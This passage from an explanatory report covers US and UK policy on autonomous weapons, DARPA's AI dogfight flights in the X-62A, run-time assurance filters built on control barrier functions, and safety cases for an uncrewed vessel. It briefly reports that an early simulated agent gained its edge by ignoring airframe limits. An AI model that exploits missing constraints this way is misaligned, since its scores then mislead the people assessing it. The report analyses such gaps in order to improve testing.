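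The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver covers only the review, so the duties to test the weapon and examine whether it is lawful still apply.

### Weapons that skip the senior review

The directive exempts four groups of weapons from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
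- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed vehicles, ships or aircraft, or bases with people in them, by attacking equipment (in the directive's term, "materiel targets") during sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that attack equipment to protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming.

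The exempt weapons still go through ordinary procurement approval, testing and legal review. The second exemption seems to cover a system like Patriot defending a base, even in automatic mode. The speed of a missile attack is a good reason to let the weapon fire by itself, but it doesn't explain why three senior officials should not examine the design years beforehand. The lighter treatment rests on the assumption that defensive weapons are less dangerous to unintended targets. The record does not support that assumption well, since the Patriot batteries that killed three airmen in 2003 were defensive systems of this type.

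The directive does not apply to autonomous capabilities in cyberspace, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance, or any autonomous system that is not a weapon. Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to include them in the directive.

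The exclusion of systems that are not weapons may matter more in the long run. Software that recommends targets to a commander can influence who dies without controlling a missile. The directive covers such software if it is part of a weapon system, since the functions it lists for semi-autonomous weapons include ranking targets and pointing them out to an operator. It is less clear whether the directive covers a separate planning agent that serves many weapons. Just Security points out that some contractors now advertise agents that plan, test and carry out several steps of an operation, and that it is unclear where these fit in the Pentagon's categories.

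### Whether a human has to be in the loop

US policy does not require a human in the loop for every strike, though many people believe it does, and the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive. The directive requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander who knows what the radar-hunting drone attacks, and decides where and when to launch it, has exercised judgment. If the reviewing officials consider that enough, the drone may make its final dive without anyone's approval.

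In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously (report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). The statement describes practice at the time and, unlike a directive, is not binding. It is also hard to reconcile with Patriot's automatic mode, unless the official meant only newer kinds of AI.

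The directive does not ban offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and most of Section 4 describes how to get one approved. It is therefore more permissive than Just Security suggests in its related claim that, on a natural reading, the US military does not currently authorise any such weapon. There is better support for Just Security's further claims that no public report shows the United States fielding one, and that the Pentagon has never directly denied doing so.

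The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is disputed partly because it is vague. Just Security notes that it has no formal definition. Human Rights Watch calls the directive as a whole an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Many campaigners prefer a requirement for "meaningful human control", which is intended to be stricter, but Just Security finds that term equally ambiguous.

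Defenders of the wording consider the vagueness deliberate and useful. The US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on the setting in which a weapon operates. A warship with seconds to stop a missile at sea, far from any civilian, needs a different arrangement from a drone searching for vehicles near a town, so a single fixed level would suit one of them badly. But this justifies leaving the level open only in the general policy. When three officials approve a particular weapon for particular conditions, they must have decided what level is appropriate, and they could state that decision and their reasons.

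The public has no example of such a decision. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report, which found that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review in the policy's first seven years. At a briefing in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to say whether any had. The reviews may well be rigorous, and some secrecy is unavoidable with weapons, but outsiders can assess only the procedure, not how officials apply it.

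### The revision ordered in 2026

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update, and called for a review every year. As of early December, the January 2023 version appears to be the latest public text, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon missed the deadline or issued an update without announcing it.

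The memorandum gives some idea of what a revision would have to contain. Its four "pillars" for military and intelligence AI are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The assurance pillar requires agencies to make sure that AI systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to test, evaluate, verify and validate them. It also restricts vendors' power to disable or alter systems that the armed forces depend on.

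The memorandum defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions, and robustness as the ability to maintain performance when conditions vary, including outside the intended ones. It defines steerability as people's ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards a set of objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action as needed.

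The definition of robustness goes beyond normal engineering practice, which only expects a system to fall back to a safe state once it leaves its operating conditions. The definition of controllability is looser than it sounds, because it is met if a person watches and corrects the system, even if no one approves its actions beforehand. If a drone destroys itself on its first target, correction after the strike can only improve later drones.

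More detailed methods may follow, as the White House also gave the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI, to be published "where appropriate", and asked for plans for an AI test range. According to an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements, not as a trade-off. Meeting both in practice depends on giving the safeguards the staff and time they need.

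### Doctrine and practice

In April 2026, the Joint Staff approved a revised doctrine on choosing targets but did not publish it, according to NDTV. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". In this report's terms, people would move from in the loop to on the loop, and in some cases out of it.

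The doctrine tempers its enthusiasm by warning against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, keeping commanders responsible for obeying the law of war, and calling for clear ethical guidelines, which it does not provide. The word "monitoring" is its weak point, because the Patriot crews were monitoring too. The directive's reviewers are supposed to check whether controls, training and procedures make monitoring effective, so the change in doctrine makes those reviews more important.

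The Government Accountability Office, the watchdog of the US Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, which include weapons and tools for tasks such as processing surveillance. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, and four said their requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI.

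Ten projects are a small sample, several were at an early stage, and the directive would not cover those that are not weapons. But the answers about monitoring are worrying, because monitoring is how a weapon's owner would learn that its surroundings have changed and that it needs new tests. KJZZ also reports that the division helping to teach the responsible AI principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

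### Faster approvals and a new command

The Pentagon is also trying to shorten approvals. On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on weapons that shoot down or disable drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the information they need. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, and commanders should weigh the dangers of both delay and using the weapon. Officials can also grant interim approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported in November that the Pentagon had replaced the memo with a "corrected copy", so some of these details may have changed.

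Much of this is reasonable, because repeating the same test for each service adds little evidence and a base without protection against drones is also unsafe. The risk is that two different uses will be treated as the same. Testing a drone interceptor in an empty desert does not show that it is safe near a civilian airport, even if the hardware and the form describing its use are identical.

Two days after signing the memo, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build and supply drones and other autonomous systems across the armed forces. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). A team called Project Agincourt is planning the command. The Pentagon is due to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January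 2027, and the command is due to reach initial capability by 1 October, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

The plans could change who tests autonomous weapons and what counts as proof. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* identifies two bodies to watch: a small Pentagon office for unmanned systems, for technology development and related testing, and a joint task force, for operational testing, training and deployment. When the same organisation tests and deploys a weapon, testers are closer to the troops who will use it, which may make the trials more realistic. But they are also under pressure to pass a weapon that their own organisation is waiting for. The Patriot tests showed that testers need the authority to delay a weapon as well as the skill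 to find its faults.

In a letter of 19 October, the project's leaders wrote that "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale". MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* notes that the letter gives no date for the start of operational testing. Combat can show whether a weapon destroys its target, but it is much worse at showing how often the weapon hits the wrong thing, because nobody may be present to record the mistake. Combat experience also cannot replace the tests that the 2023 directive requires before fielding. The directive counts any operational use as fielding, even of a prototype and whatever the procurement route. A new autonomous weapon that is not exempt therefore needs the directive's senior approval before it first goes into combat, unless the Deputy Secretary waives the review.

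Congress may also shape the command. Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would authorise a similar body, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, with its own budget line, career fields and authority over operational testing. Only the Senate's version contains the provision, according to National Law Review, and by December Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support for the new command in the bill as shaky.

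Sources disagree on whether the Pentagon needs Congress to create a new combatant command. Vincent writes that it requires a statute, while National Law Review argues that the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days. The second view seems better supported, since National Law Review cites the relevant law and the re-establishment of US Space Command in 2019. The special budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may still need legislation. If Congress doesn't pass any, the secretary can delegate the powers he already has, according to the planners' memo.

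## Learning software that flew a fighter aircraft

Outsiders rarely see the test evidence that the Pentagon's directive requires, but the Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) is a partial exception. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, began ACE in 2019 to develop AI that pilots could trust in air combat. In 2023 the programme's software flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. The software had learned to fly by trial and error, and engineers changed it almost daily. They could take that risk because an older, separate safety system could take control of the aircraft at any moment.

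### From the simulator to a crewed opponent

DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) traces the work back to a contest in August 2020, when AI agents flew simulated F-16s against one another. The winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. According to The Washington Times (2024), nobody had yet trained that agent to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, and that engineers added one before the live flights. An agent has an advantage if it can ignore limits that pilots obey, so the score was a poor guide to how the agent would perform in a real aircraft.

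The agents learned through reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and receives a numerical reward when they turn out well. In *Autonomy for the World*, Shield AI, one of the developers, describes millions of simulated dogfights a day against increasingly strong opponents. To qualify for live flight, an agent was expected to win more than 90% of the fights it began in an attacking position and lose fewer than 10% of those it began on the defensive. It then had to run on real aircraft hardware on the ground.

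DARPA had planned to fly small aircraft next, but went straight to the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. This saved at least a year but removed a stage at which mistakes would have had less serious consequences. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counts 12 flights with AI agents between 1 and 16 December 2022, some for ACE and some for its own programme on longer-range combat. All the opponents were simulated. DARPA reported no major problems, but did report "some differences" from the simulator.

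DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports an official total of 21 ACE flights between December 2022 and September 2023. That September, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16, first defensively, then offensively, then nose to nose. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which would put them about 1.1 seconds from a collision if that was their closing speed.

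Across the 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers updated the software overnight and flew it the next morning. They also loaded changes while the jet waited to take off, and crews switched between versions of an agent in the air, as an officer explained in Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). This is an efficient way to improve an agent, but it means the flights can't be combined into a reliability figure for any one version. Even if the software had not changed, applying the earlier 3/n rule to 21 clean flights would give an upper bound no better than about one dangerous failure in seven flights.

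### The safety pilots and the safety trips

Two pilots sat in the X-62A during the dogfights, ready to disengage the AI. They never had to, according to the Air Force's own account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024).

The aircraft also had an automatic system of "safety trips", which The Air Current says was first proven in the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the jet nears a limit, the system disengages the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Engineers did not change the system when they upgraded the jet for AI in 2022. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots", but said that every test was "low risk", meaning no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight.

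The pilots never using the switch is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. An automatic trip would end a dangerous manoeuvre without anyone touching the switch, and Kohler doesn't report how many trips occurred. According to an AFRL official, the trips also let engineers rewrite flight-critical software and fly the updated agents within hours without airworthiness problems. Confidence in the agents depended on the test aircraft, so it would not carry over if they were moved to another aircraft.

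Flying reports DARPA's claim that the AI broke none of the training rules that human pilots follow. Shield AI says the aim was "near-zero" safety violations, and that a fight was to be called off if a jet dropped below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. The two accounts are compatible, but neither includes flight logs that an outsider could check.

The agents followed the written rules, but test pilots found in flight that the AI closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. Shield AI's engineers then added a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance. This is an example of validation, because experienced pilots noticed a problem that the written rules did not cover.

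### What the dogfights left open

Officials have classified the results of the dogfights. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in December 2023 after a DARPA briefing that the "AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He also argued that "If a human being is in the loop, you will lose", because a pilot needs tenths of a second to react and software needs far less. Kendall was a strong advocate of military AI, and he flew in the X-62A in May 2024. But if he is right about speed, slow human reactions are also a safety problem, because a safety pilot with 1.1 seconds to prevent a collision has little time to notice the mistake and even less to correct it.

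The Pentagon's summary, quoted by DefenseScoop, describes the work as coming "in advance of formal verification methods for AI-based autonomy", so nobody had formally verified the learned software itself. Kohler writes that the flights proved it possible to use such software safely in the air. That claim is fair only for the conditions tested, which were a few dozen flights with two pilots and 200 monitored limits.

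*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors and had not faced contested environments or uncooperative opponents. The Air Force has since begun testing with live sensors. In 2026, an onboard agent used live infrared data to intercept a T-38 training jet 27 times over eight flights, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors*.

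### How run-time assurance works

The safety trips are an early form of run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes it as a filter between a controller and the machine it controls. It has four parts:

- The learned controller proposes a command, such as a roll or a pull on the stick. Nobody needs to verify it.
- The monitor repeatedly reads the aircraft's height, speed and attitude, and works out whether the backup could still keep it safe.
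- The backup is a simple manoeuvre, such as levelling the wings and pulling up, which engineers can verify.
- The switching rule lets the learned command through while the backup could still succeed, and puts the backup in charge just before it could not.

*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) emphasises that this design isolates the unverified part of the system. The proof has to hold whatever the learned controller commands, so retraining the controller does not invalidate it, provided the aircraft, sensors and backup stay the same. Many F-16s already have a version of this design for human pilots, which rolls the wings level and pulls up when it predicts that the jet will hit the ground.

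Engineers define "safe" with a function. Let x be the state of the aircraft, meaning the list of numbers that describe its height, speed, attitude and so on. The function h(x) turns that list into one number, the safety margin. The safe set contains every state for which

h(x) ≥ 0

To keep the aircraft in that set, the filter allows only commands that satisfy the barrier condition:

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

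Here t is time and dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes. Engineers choose the function α, which must equal zero when h is zero and grow as h grows. The margin can therefore shrink quickly while it is large, but more slowly as it approaches zero. At zero it cannot shrink, so an aircraft that starts inside the set and always meets the condition stays inside it. If the controls can always satisfy the condition, h is called a control barrier function.

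Finding such a function takes care. The margin has to include speed as well as height above a floor, because a jet 10 metres above the floor and descending at 100 metres per second has a positive height margin but can't stop in time.

### An altitude floor, worked through

Suppose a training range has an altitude floor. Let z be the jet's height above it and v its rate of descent, 100 m/s. The backup pulls up with a net upward acceleration a of 30 m/s², which a pilot would feel as roughly 4 g. Under constant acceleration, the jet loses v²/2a of height before it stops descending, or about 167 metres. A suitable margin is the height left over after that:

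h(x) = z − v²/2a

During a full pull-up, the height and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant. A jet that begins a full pull-up at h = 0 levels out exactly on the floor.

Real controls do not respond at once. If the backup needs half a second to take effect, the jet falls another v × 0.5 = 50 metres first. The backup must therefore take over at

z = v²/2a + v × 0.5 ≈ 167 + 50 = 217 metres

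The figure drops to 67 metres at half the rate of descent and rises to 767 metres at double the rate, because the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed.

A plain switch leaves the learned controller alone until 217 metres and then overrides it completely. Other filters apply the barrier condition continuously and change the command only as much as necessary. With α(h) = 0.5h (h in metres, α in metres per second) and no delay, a steady descent at 100 m/s may continue until h falls to 200, at a height of about 367 metres. If the jet is still descending that fast when h reaches 100, it must pull up with at least half of its available 30 m/s². The continuous filter intervenes earlier but avoids a sudden jolt.

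All of this depends on the measurements and the model being right. If the monitor still acts at what it believes is 217 metres with a descent of 100 m/s, quite ordinary errors put the jet through the floor:

| What differs from the design | Where the jet levels out |
|---|---|
| Nothing | On the floor |
| The altimeter reads 30 m too high | 30 m below |
| The true rate of descent is 110 m/s | 40 m below |
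| The pull-up achieves only 25 m/s² | 33 m below |
| The delay is 0.7 s | 20 m below |
| The learned controller steepens the dive by 10 m/s² during the delay | 18 m below |

Designers can allow for such errors by making the backup take over earlier. To cover the altimeter and speed errors together, it would have to act at about 287 metres, leaving the jet 70 metres less usable height at that speed. This margin covers errors only up to the size the designers assumed, and a frozen altimeter could produce a larger one. The last row matters especially for learned software, because the proof has to assume the worst command the controller could give before the backup takes effect.

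### Testing a filter in flight

The method has flown on the X-62A, though with a person at the controls. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report five flights in September 2024 in which a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. Their filter, Guardrails, predicts what would happen if the backup, a level 180-degree turn, began immediately. It takes the smallest safety margin along that predicted path and uses it to blend two commands:

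command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup

The weight λ is close to 0 when the margin is large and rises to 1 at the boundary, so control shifts away from the pilot gradually.

Guardrails completed all 14 test points and kept the jet between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, even while the pilot pushed against both. Measured forces exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g, because the filter capped the command but the real controls responded in a more complicated way than its model assumed. The model also treated the jet as a single point and ignored wind. Near the floor, the jet bounced up and down as the pilot and the filter countered each other's inputs, and the filter began to act fairly far above the floor. A stricter filter would have reduced the bouncing, but Singletary and colleagues wanted the pilot to keep some control. Singletary runs a company that sells this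 kind of technology, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

A pilot who deliberately tries to exceed the limits is a demanding test, but learned software might push against them differently, for instance with rapid reversals that no human pilot would make. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a related filter to an autopilot trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. In April 2026 the Air Force tested both elements on the real aircraft in a campaign called HAVE HOLIDAYS. A caption from Tinker Air Force Base describes an outside developer's agent and "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by users. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that researchers evaluated the rules but gives no results.

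### Hazards that do not fit in h(x)

A barrier can prevent a hazard only if engineers can express it as a function of the aircraft's state and the aircraft's sensors can measure it. Hitting the ground, crossing an airspace boundary and colliding with another aircraft whose position is known all qualify. Barriers can also enforce some rules about firing. The ACE team tested whether its agents respected "clear avenues of fire", and a filter could block a shot while a friendly jet with a known position is in the way.

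Whether a target is lawful depends on who is in the other aircraft, what they are doing and what harm the attack would cause to bystanders, none of which can be calculated from height and speed. An engineer could add a variable for "enemy", but its value would come from an identification system or a trained classifier. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had such a variable, and its value was wrong. A perfect barrier would have kept the missile within its flight limits but would not have stopped it from hitting the aircraft.

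Constraints can also conflict. Singletary and colleagues combine their constraints by taking the smallest margin, which works if one manoeuvre can satisfy them all. A jet caught between the altitude floor and an aircraft directly above it may have no such manoeuvre, so the filter has to keep the jet out of that situation.

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, which began in 2017, tried to address some of these limits. It aimed to check a learning system throughout its life by combining design-stage analysis, monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs during use, and an assurance argument that changes with the evidence. One of its test problems was an aircraft that steered along a runway using a camera and a neural network. Singletary and colleagues count this kind of taxiing among the successes of run-time assurance, though it is a favourable case because an aircraft on the ground can stop.

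Safety analysts can also look for hazards before writing a barrier function. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) examines a planned test in which a neural network would fly one aircraft in formation with another, under run-time assurance. The test was limited to daylight, two aircraft, preplanned scenarios and no adversary, with a safety pilot ready to take over. These conditions are strict for a filter that is supposed to make the network safe, but they are sensible because the analysis covers mistakes in coordination and procedure that no barrier function h(x) includes.

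### Uncrewed fighters in 2025 and 2026

The Air Force wants to use what it learned from ACE in Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. These aircraft have no seat for a safety pilot. The X-62A's backup only has to stabilise the jet and hand it to a human, but an uncrewed jet's backup may have to complete the recovery itself, particularly if an enemy has jammed the radio.

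Two designs lead the programme, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025. It later flew for more than four hours on another company's autonomy software while an operator on the ground sent it mission-level commands, as Taylor describes in *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*. Both makers won production contracts in June 2026.

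Much of the field testing came after those contracts. *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (Military Embedded Systems, 2026) reports that YFQ-44As flew repeatedly from a Nevada base in July, while crews practised refuelling and loading inert missiles, and the Air Force's operational testers collected data. In September, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) described plans for the aircraft to join their first large exercise, Emerald Flag. Buying before this evidence comes in shortens the programme but, as with Patriot, makes a serious fault more expensive to correct.

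In October an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in the air. According to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*, the pilot sent high-level orders and the jet's software worked out the manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The Air Force plans to have 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and calls them semi-autonomous. Under the directive, that label fits only if the pilot's orders, not the software, determine the targets.

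*YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reported on 2 December that General Atomics' aircraft had launched an air-to-air missile from its internal bay in an Air Force test. Such a launch can show that the missile leaves the aircraft cleanly. Testing how well a pilot and the software choose a target together is harder because it requires trials with friendly and civilian aircraft in the same airspace.

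## The British rules on dependable military AI and the safety case

An uncrewed jet or boat has no pilot aboard to take over from its software, so somebody has to argue beforehand that it is safe enough to use. The UK relies on two documents for this. Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), sets rules on AI for the ministry's own staff. Defence Standard 00-056 (often written 00-56), the ministry's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), requires contractors whose products could endanger life to produce a safety case, whether or not those products use AI.

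JSP 936 is broader than the Pentagon's directive, which covers only weapons. It applies to target recognition, autonomous vehicles, planning tools and language models used in personnel departments, but not to search engines or low-risk office software. The ministry declines to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because it believes compliance depends on how a system works rather than what it does. The ministry also requires "meaningful human control", the phrase many campaigners prefer, but defines it loosely as "context-appropriate human involvement".

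### Who owns the risk

Under Defence Standard 00-056, an accountable person in the ministry remains responsible for the risk to life from each system. Only that person can judge whether the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. A risk is as low as reasonably practicable when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The ministry must reduce an intolerable risk whatever the cost. The contractor supplies the analysis and evidence and cannot claim the Crown's immunity from prosecution.

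JSP 936 adds a separate line of responsibility for AI. Each of the ministry's main divisions, such as the Navy, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to ensure that its AI projects have suitable assurance. Every major organisation in the ministry now has one, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. Each division's executive board must also send the Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, a yearly statement of ethical assurance backed by evidence that an auditor can check. When a project moves from developers to an operational unit, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk.

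The policy also states that an operator is not solely responsible for how an AI system behaves. The ministry has to identify the people responsible for other contributing factors, such as the training data. If the US Army had applied this rule to Patriot in 2003, it would have had to identify the people who set the classification criteria and the training standards, as well as those on duty when the missiles launched.

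### How the risk rating determines who approves

Each use of AI receives an ethical risk rating that combines how likely a harm is with how serious it would be. "Ethical" has a wide meaning here and includes physical injury, unfair bias and unreliable behaviour.

| Risk rating | Who must approve |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
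| Major | Defence-wide bodies, such as the committees that approve requirements and investments |
| Moderate or minor | The division, which may delegate the decision |

Uses of AI to apply force, and novel or contentious uses, merit special attention. A specialist AI policy unit must see them if the risk warrants a decision at the top of the department. US officials first consider whether the weapon or a person selects the target, whereas British officials consider how much risk remains.

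The rating measures residual risk, the risk left once safeguards are in place and working as intended. That is a sensible measure of a system's danger, but it is a doubtful basis for deciding how closely to examine the system, because a team that overestimates its safeguards will also reduce the scrutiny they get. For example, a team that counted on attentive operators might have given Patriot's automatic mode a low risk rating. Outsiders can't check how the ministry guards against this because its risk assessment toolkit is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for teams developing military AI.

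The rules are firmer on when AI must not be used. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, its users must withdraw it until the appropriate level of management has reviewed it. Projects must not adopt AI if vague requirements or unpredictable behaviour make its assurance too uncertain.

### What a project has to record

For major and higher risks, the Ministry of Defence expects teams to record why they chose AI over existing technology. They must then analyse the hazards that AI introduces, define the operating conditions, and record where all the data came from. Every model must come with information on its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses. After an update, teams must test old behaviours as well as new ones. Once the system is in service, they must monitor its performance and its surroundings.

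Engineers normally trace each safety requirement to the code that implements it, and back again. Machine learning often prevents this, because no line of code corresponds to a requirement such as "recognise a small boat". The team must instead show that the training method and the data requirements together meet the intent of the original requirement. This is weaker proof, and the ministry acknowledges that it increases risk.

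The Ministry of Defence described JSP 936 as an "aiming point or ideal end state" when it published the policy, because many supporting tools were unfinished. According to its *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024), the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency were among the first to apply the policy, and the panel discussed the need to budget for training, skills and technical assurance. Cockburn and Farrow's *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (2026) examines practical problems in applying the policy, according to a summary on PulseAugur. The study reviews the policy's requirements, so it can't show how often real projects meet them.

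### A safety case for an uncrewed vessel

Suppose the Royal Navy orders a 12-metre uncrewed boat to survey the seabed in coastal waters that it shares with ferries, trawlers and kayaks. The boat has a radar and a camera. A trained model recognises other craft in the camera's pictures, and conventional software then plans a course. An operator ashore monitors the boat by radio and can intervene.

The contractor's top claim is that the risk of collision during survey work is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The claim depends on its context, which is daylight, moderate seas, a speed of up to 10 knots, waters outside harbours and shipping lanes, and one specified version of the boat. The context also includes the international collision regulations, which, for example, normally require a powered vessel to give way to another powered vessel crossing from its right.

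Four sub-claims support the top claim:

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The boat detects other craft at least one nautical mile away | Tests on recordings that the developers did not use in training; sea trials with craft of many sizes |
| It chooses a course that follows the regulations and keeps a safe distance | Simulated encounters; review by experienced mariners; trials against crewed boats |
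| Its engine and steering carry out that course in time | Turning and stopping trials; analysis of how each part can fail |
| It reaches a safe state if a part fails or conditions exceed the limits | Trials with blocked sensors and a severed radio link |

The one-mile figure is based on a vessel approaching head-on at 20 knots while the boat makes 10, so the gap closes at 30 knots, or half a nautical mile per minute. If the boat needs one minute to confirm the contact, choose a course and turn clear, detection at one mile leaves a minute to spare. If a speedboat approached at 50 knots, the gap would close in one minute, leaving no margin. The contractor must therefore increase the detection range or justify assuming that no such speedboats will be there.

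Suppose the tests show that the radar and the camera each miss one craft in 100. The contractor multiplies the two figures and claims that both miss the same craft only once in 10,000 encounters. An assessor objects that heavy rain can blind both sensors. If heavy rain affects one encounter in 20 and accounts for all the misses, each sensor must miss one craft in five in heavy rain. Even if their misses in those conditions are otherwise unrelated, both will miss one craft in 25, which is one in 500 across all encounters and 20 times the claimed rate. The detection claim therefore fails, and so does the top claim, even if all the contractor's test results are correct.

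The contractor could repair the case by excluding heavy rain from the operating conditions, but the boat would then need a reliable way to detect heavy rain and the fourth sub-claim would need new evidence. The officer who sends the boat out would also need to know about the limit. For this purpose, Defence Standard 00-056 provides for a "command summary" that sets out the assumptions and limits for safe use. The standard also ranks removing a hazard above engineering controls, and engineering controls above procedures that depend on people. Choosing an empty survey area or fitting a better sensor therefore ranks above asking the operator ashore to look out for kayaks.

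### How York's methods build the argument

The standard leaves the choice of method to the contractor, who has to justify it. One option for the boat's camera model is the University of York's AMLAS method. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the method into six stages, each ending with a template argument that engineers complete with their own evidence.

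The engineers first decide which safety requirement the learned part has to meet. If the radar does some of the detection, they may have less to prove about the model. A human supervisor can also reduce the model's share of the requirement, but engineers who rely on one have to account for automation bias.

They then turn the requirement into something they can measure. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a self-driving car has to identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. The box the model draws around a pedestrian may therefore be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. For the boat, engineers might require the model to find 99 out of 100 craft at one nautical mile and place each within two degrees of its true bearing. AMLAS takes the safety requirement from the analysis of the whole system, and the argument states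 this explicitly as an assumption, so AMLAS does not establish whether 99 out of 100 is enough.

JSP 936 recommends that the data be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. These four properties come from a paper by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson; Calinescu and Paterson also worked on AMLAS. Relevant pictures for the boat would come from the same type of camera as its own, mounted at the same height above the water. A balanced set might show kayaks more often than they appear at sea, so that the model learns to recognise them.

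During training, engineers build and test a model. The main danger is that they tune it too closely to the pictures they are using and it does worse at sea. For verification, JSP 936 therefore calls for a separate team with data kept apart from the training set. That team should report results for each type of craft, because a model could find 99% of all craft while missing a third of the kayaks. If the model fails, the engineers may have to return to the training, the data or the requirement. Deployment means installing the model on the boat and testing it again, since a slower processor or salt on the lens could make it perform worse than it did in the laboratory.

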